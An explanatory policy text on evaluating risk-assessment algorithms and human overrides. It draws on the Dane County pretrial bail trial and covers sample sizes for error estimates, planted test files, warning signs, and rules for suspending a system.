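The trial that Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed shows how much researchers can learn when some outcomes are missing. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to release the arrested person without payment or require cash bail. An algorithm called the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses age and criminal history to score the risk that the person will miss court or commit a crime. A local formula turns the scores into a recommendation.

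The analysis covers 1,891 first arrests. The judge saw the algorithm's recommendation in a randomly chosen half of the cases and decided the rest without it. Defendants did not know which group they were in. The researchers had the recommendations for both groups.

Suppose the judge decides 1,000 people's cases with advice and 1,000 without it. Because people were assigned to the two groups at random, each group has about the same number who would commit no crime if released. If the judge releases 500 of these people without advice and 520 with it, advice has spared about 20 people unnecessary bail. The researchers can estimate this difference without knowing how many such people there were in total. They can directly count the other kind of error, releases followed by a crime.

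No group had its bail set by the algorithm alone, so the researchers could only calculate a range for how it would have performed. Suppose that the judge releases 150 people for whom the algorithm recommended bail, and 110 of them commit no crime. The algorithm would have been wrong about those 110 and right about the other 40, so it would have made 70 more mistakes than the judge. Suppose also that the judge demands bail from 50 people whom the algorithm would have released. Nobody knows what those 50 would have done if released. If none would have committed a crime, the algorithm would have made only 20 more mistakes than the judge, and if all would have, 120 more. The judge does better in either case. If the judge had demanded bail from more people whom the algorithm would have released, the range could have been too wide to show which does better.

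In the real trial, seeing the recommendation made the judge about 5.6 percentage points more likely to agree with it, but did not significantly change the share of wrong decisions. The algorithm alone would have imposed unnecessary bail more often than the judge did, as would Llama3, a language model given the same information. The judge's decisions were clearly better than the algorithm's if unnecessary bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by a crime. If it is less bad than that, neither was clearly better.

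Ben-Michael and colleagues used interim data on about 40 per cent of the trial's cases. The summary of the final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), also found that advice changed decisions without improving outcomes. Among people with the second-highest score for new crime, 45 per cent avoided cash bail when the recommendation was available, compared with 58 per cent when it was not. Among all defendants, 28 per cent were involved in new criminal activity when the recommendation was available and 27 per cent when it was not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not change significantly either.

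Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The scores did not separate high-risk from low-risk people well, and bail may have deterred very few people. They estimate that only about 5 per cent of arrested people would misbehave if released without payment but not if asked for bail.

Ben-Michael and colleagues count a decision to impose bail as right if the person would have committed a crime when released, even if bail would not have prevented it. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure that also considers what would happen under bail. It requires the stronger assumption that the researchers know everything relevant that influenced the judge. This is plausible in their trial of the PSA in Utah, because judges there worked from written files that the researchers obtained.

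The Utah trial, with 9,855 cases, also shows why an agency should be cautious about relying on another agency's results. Dane County's judge was usually more lenient than the recommendation. In Utah, the recommendation was release but the judge demanded cash bail in 53 per cent of all cases where judges did not see the recommendation, and in 46 per cent where they did. The more weight Imai and colleagues gave to the harm of bail, the more their results favoured showing judges the recommendation.

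### Estimating *c* and *d*

An agency can estimate both rates by re-examining a random sample of decisions and recording the algorithm's output, the official's decision and the right answer for each. It can then estimate *c* from the cases where the output was wrong and *d* from those where it was right.

At 95 per cent confidence, the margin of error for a share *p* measured on *n* cases is about

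1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

The margin is widest when *p* is 0.5, so an agency needs about 96 wrong outputs to know *c* within 10 percentage points. If one output in ten is wrong, the agency has to re-examine about 960 cases to find them. The same sample contains about 864 right outputs, enough to estimate a *d* of 5 per cent within about 1.5 percentage points.

This may still not settle whether override helps. In the earlier example of an algorithm that is right 90 per cent of the time, officials with a *c* of 0.40 break even when *d* is about 0.044. If *d* is estimated at 0.05, its true value could be anywhere from 0.035 to 0.065, which is on either side of that point. Officials in that example reduced accuracy by half a percentage point, and measuring the change to within half a point would take about 13,000 cases.

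Re-examining only overrides takes less work. When a decision has two possible answers, override improves accuracy if more than half of the overrides are right. In the example, 40 of 85 were right, or 47 per cent. An agency could measure that share to within 3 percentage points by re-examining about 1,100 overrides. But this would not reveal the errors that officials did not override, so the agency could not use it to estimate *c*.

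These margins apply to the office as a whole and assume that cases are independent. An agency that wants equally precise estimates for each official needs 96 wrong outputs per official. Predictions need further care because, as Liu and colleagues point out, an official can make the best decision on the information available and still look wrong afterwards.

### Planting known errors

An agency can avoid re-examining 960 cases by giving officials 96 test files that it knows contain wrong outputs. It also needs files with right outputs to measure *d*. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) used a similar approach, testing 259 clinicians on cases with known diagnoses. Some worked without AI, some saw every prediction, and some saw a version that withheld potentially harmful predictions. Withholding those predictions reduced the overall harm from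 automation bias but increased false negatives.

The agency should make test files from invented or closed cases, since a planted error in a live claim could cost someone a payment if the official missed it. It should tell staff beforehand that some files will be tests, but not which ones. It should use the first results to improve training and screens rather than to discipline people, or officials may start overriding anything unusual to protect themselves. Test files also take time away from real applicants. At 20 minutes each, 96 files would take 32 hours.

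Officials who recognise a test will probably check the files more carefully, which would make *c* look too high. They may also become suspicious if half of the files in a session are wrong. Mixing the 96 files into several months of ordinary work avoids this, but the software must prevent them from triggering payments or letters. The errors should be copies of real ones, including manipulated documents, in roughly the proportions that the office encounters. A test with obvious, invented errors would not show whether officials catch less obvious ones.

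### Warning signs after launch

Zottola, Desmarais and Chen (2025), in *Local validation of the Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County, South Dakota*, recommend monitoring how officials use overrides and how these affect decisions. Most warning signs have an innocent explanation as well as a worrying one:

| Sign | Possible innocent cause | Possible problem | First check |
|---|---|---|---|
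| Overrides near zero | The algorithm is very accurate | Officials have stopped checking | Planted test files |
| A few officials make most overrides | They handle the hardest cases | Favouritism or poor judgement | Blind review of their cases |
| Most overrides concern one applicant group | The algorithm lacks facts about that group | Discrimination | Share of overrides that are right in each group |
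| Faster decisions | Practice, or simpler cases | Officials no longer read the evidence | Logs of which documents they opened |
| More successful appeals | Appealing has become easier | A new fault or bad data | Causes of the reversed decisions |
| A jump in scores at the threshold | Legitimate corrections | Manipulation | Comparison with scores from before people knew the formula |

When an agency compares overrides across groups, it needs to check their direction as well as their number. If officials override equally often for two groups, but towards approval for one and refusal for the other, the override rates will not show the difference. *What's Happening in Pretrial Justice?* (Shang, 2025) reports that judges in New York City do not follow assessment recommendations and are not consistent across races.

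### When to suspend, and who decides

An agency should suspend refusals and cuts immediately if several successful appeals reveal the same fault, or if a random check finds more wrong refusals than a limit set in advance. Suppose an agency expects 10 per cent of refusals to be wrong and re-examines 50 each week. If it suspends them when 11 or more of the 50 are wrong, it has about a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm in any week, and about a 40 per cent chance of at least one in a year. If the true error rate rises to 30 per cent, it has a 92 per cent chance of noticing within a week.

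A jump at the threshold calls for a narrower response. The agency should stop automatic approvals in the affected range and send those claims to officials while it investigates, since most of the claimants may be honest. The other signs justify an investigation but do not justify a suspension by themselves. If one official appears to be favouring friends, the agency should suspend that person's right to override rather than the whole system. If test files show that officials miss most errors, the agency should stop relying on their review as a safeguard and suspend any refusals that depend on it.

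A named manager should be able to suspend the system the same day a problem appears, without asking permission. That manager should not be responsible for the system's launch or its savings target. Someone independent, such as an internal auditor, should approve the restart after reviewing the cause of the problem and a test of the repair. People who answer to the public should decide whether to abandon the system permanently.

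According to openresearch.amsterdam, the Amsterdam pilot did well on the chosen measures but ended because of the city council's concerns. Lighthouse Reports instead describes worse performance and new bias. An agency can avoid some of this disagreement by publishing, before launch, its measures and the limits at which it would stop a pilot. Liu and colleagues likewise recommend clear rules for stopping trials early, though they say researchers have done little work on such rules for social programmes.

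The power to suspend an algorithm is useful only if officials can take over. If the algorithm normally decides 900 of an office's 1,000 weekly claims, staff cannot suddenly handle all of them. The office needs a plan for which claims to handle first, with existing payments continuing in the meantime. Throughout the year, sending a random share of claims to officials without the algorithm's advice would keep them in practice and provide the comparison group that Amsterdam lacked.
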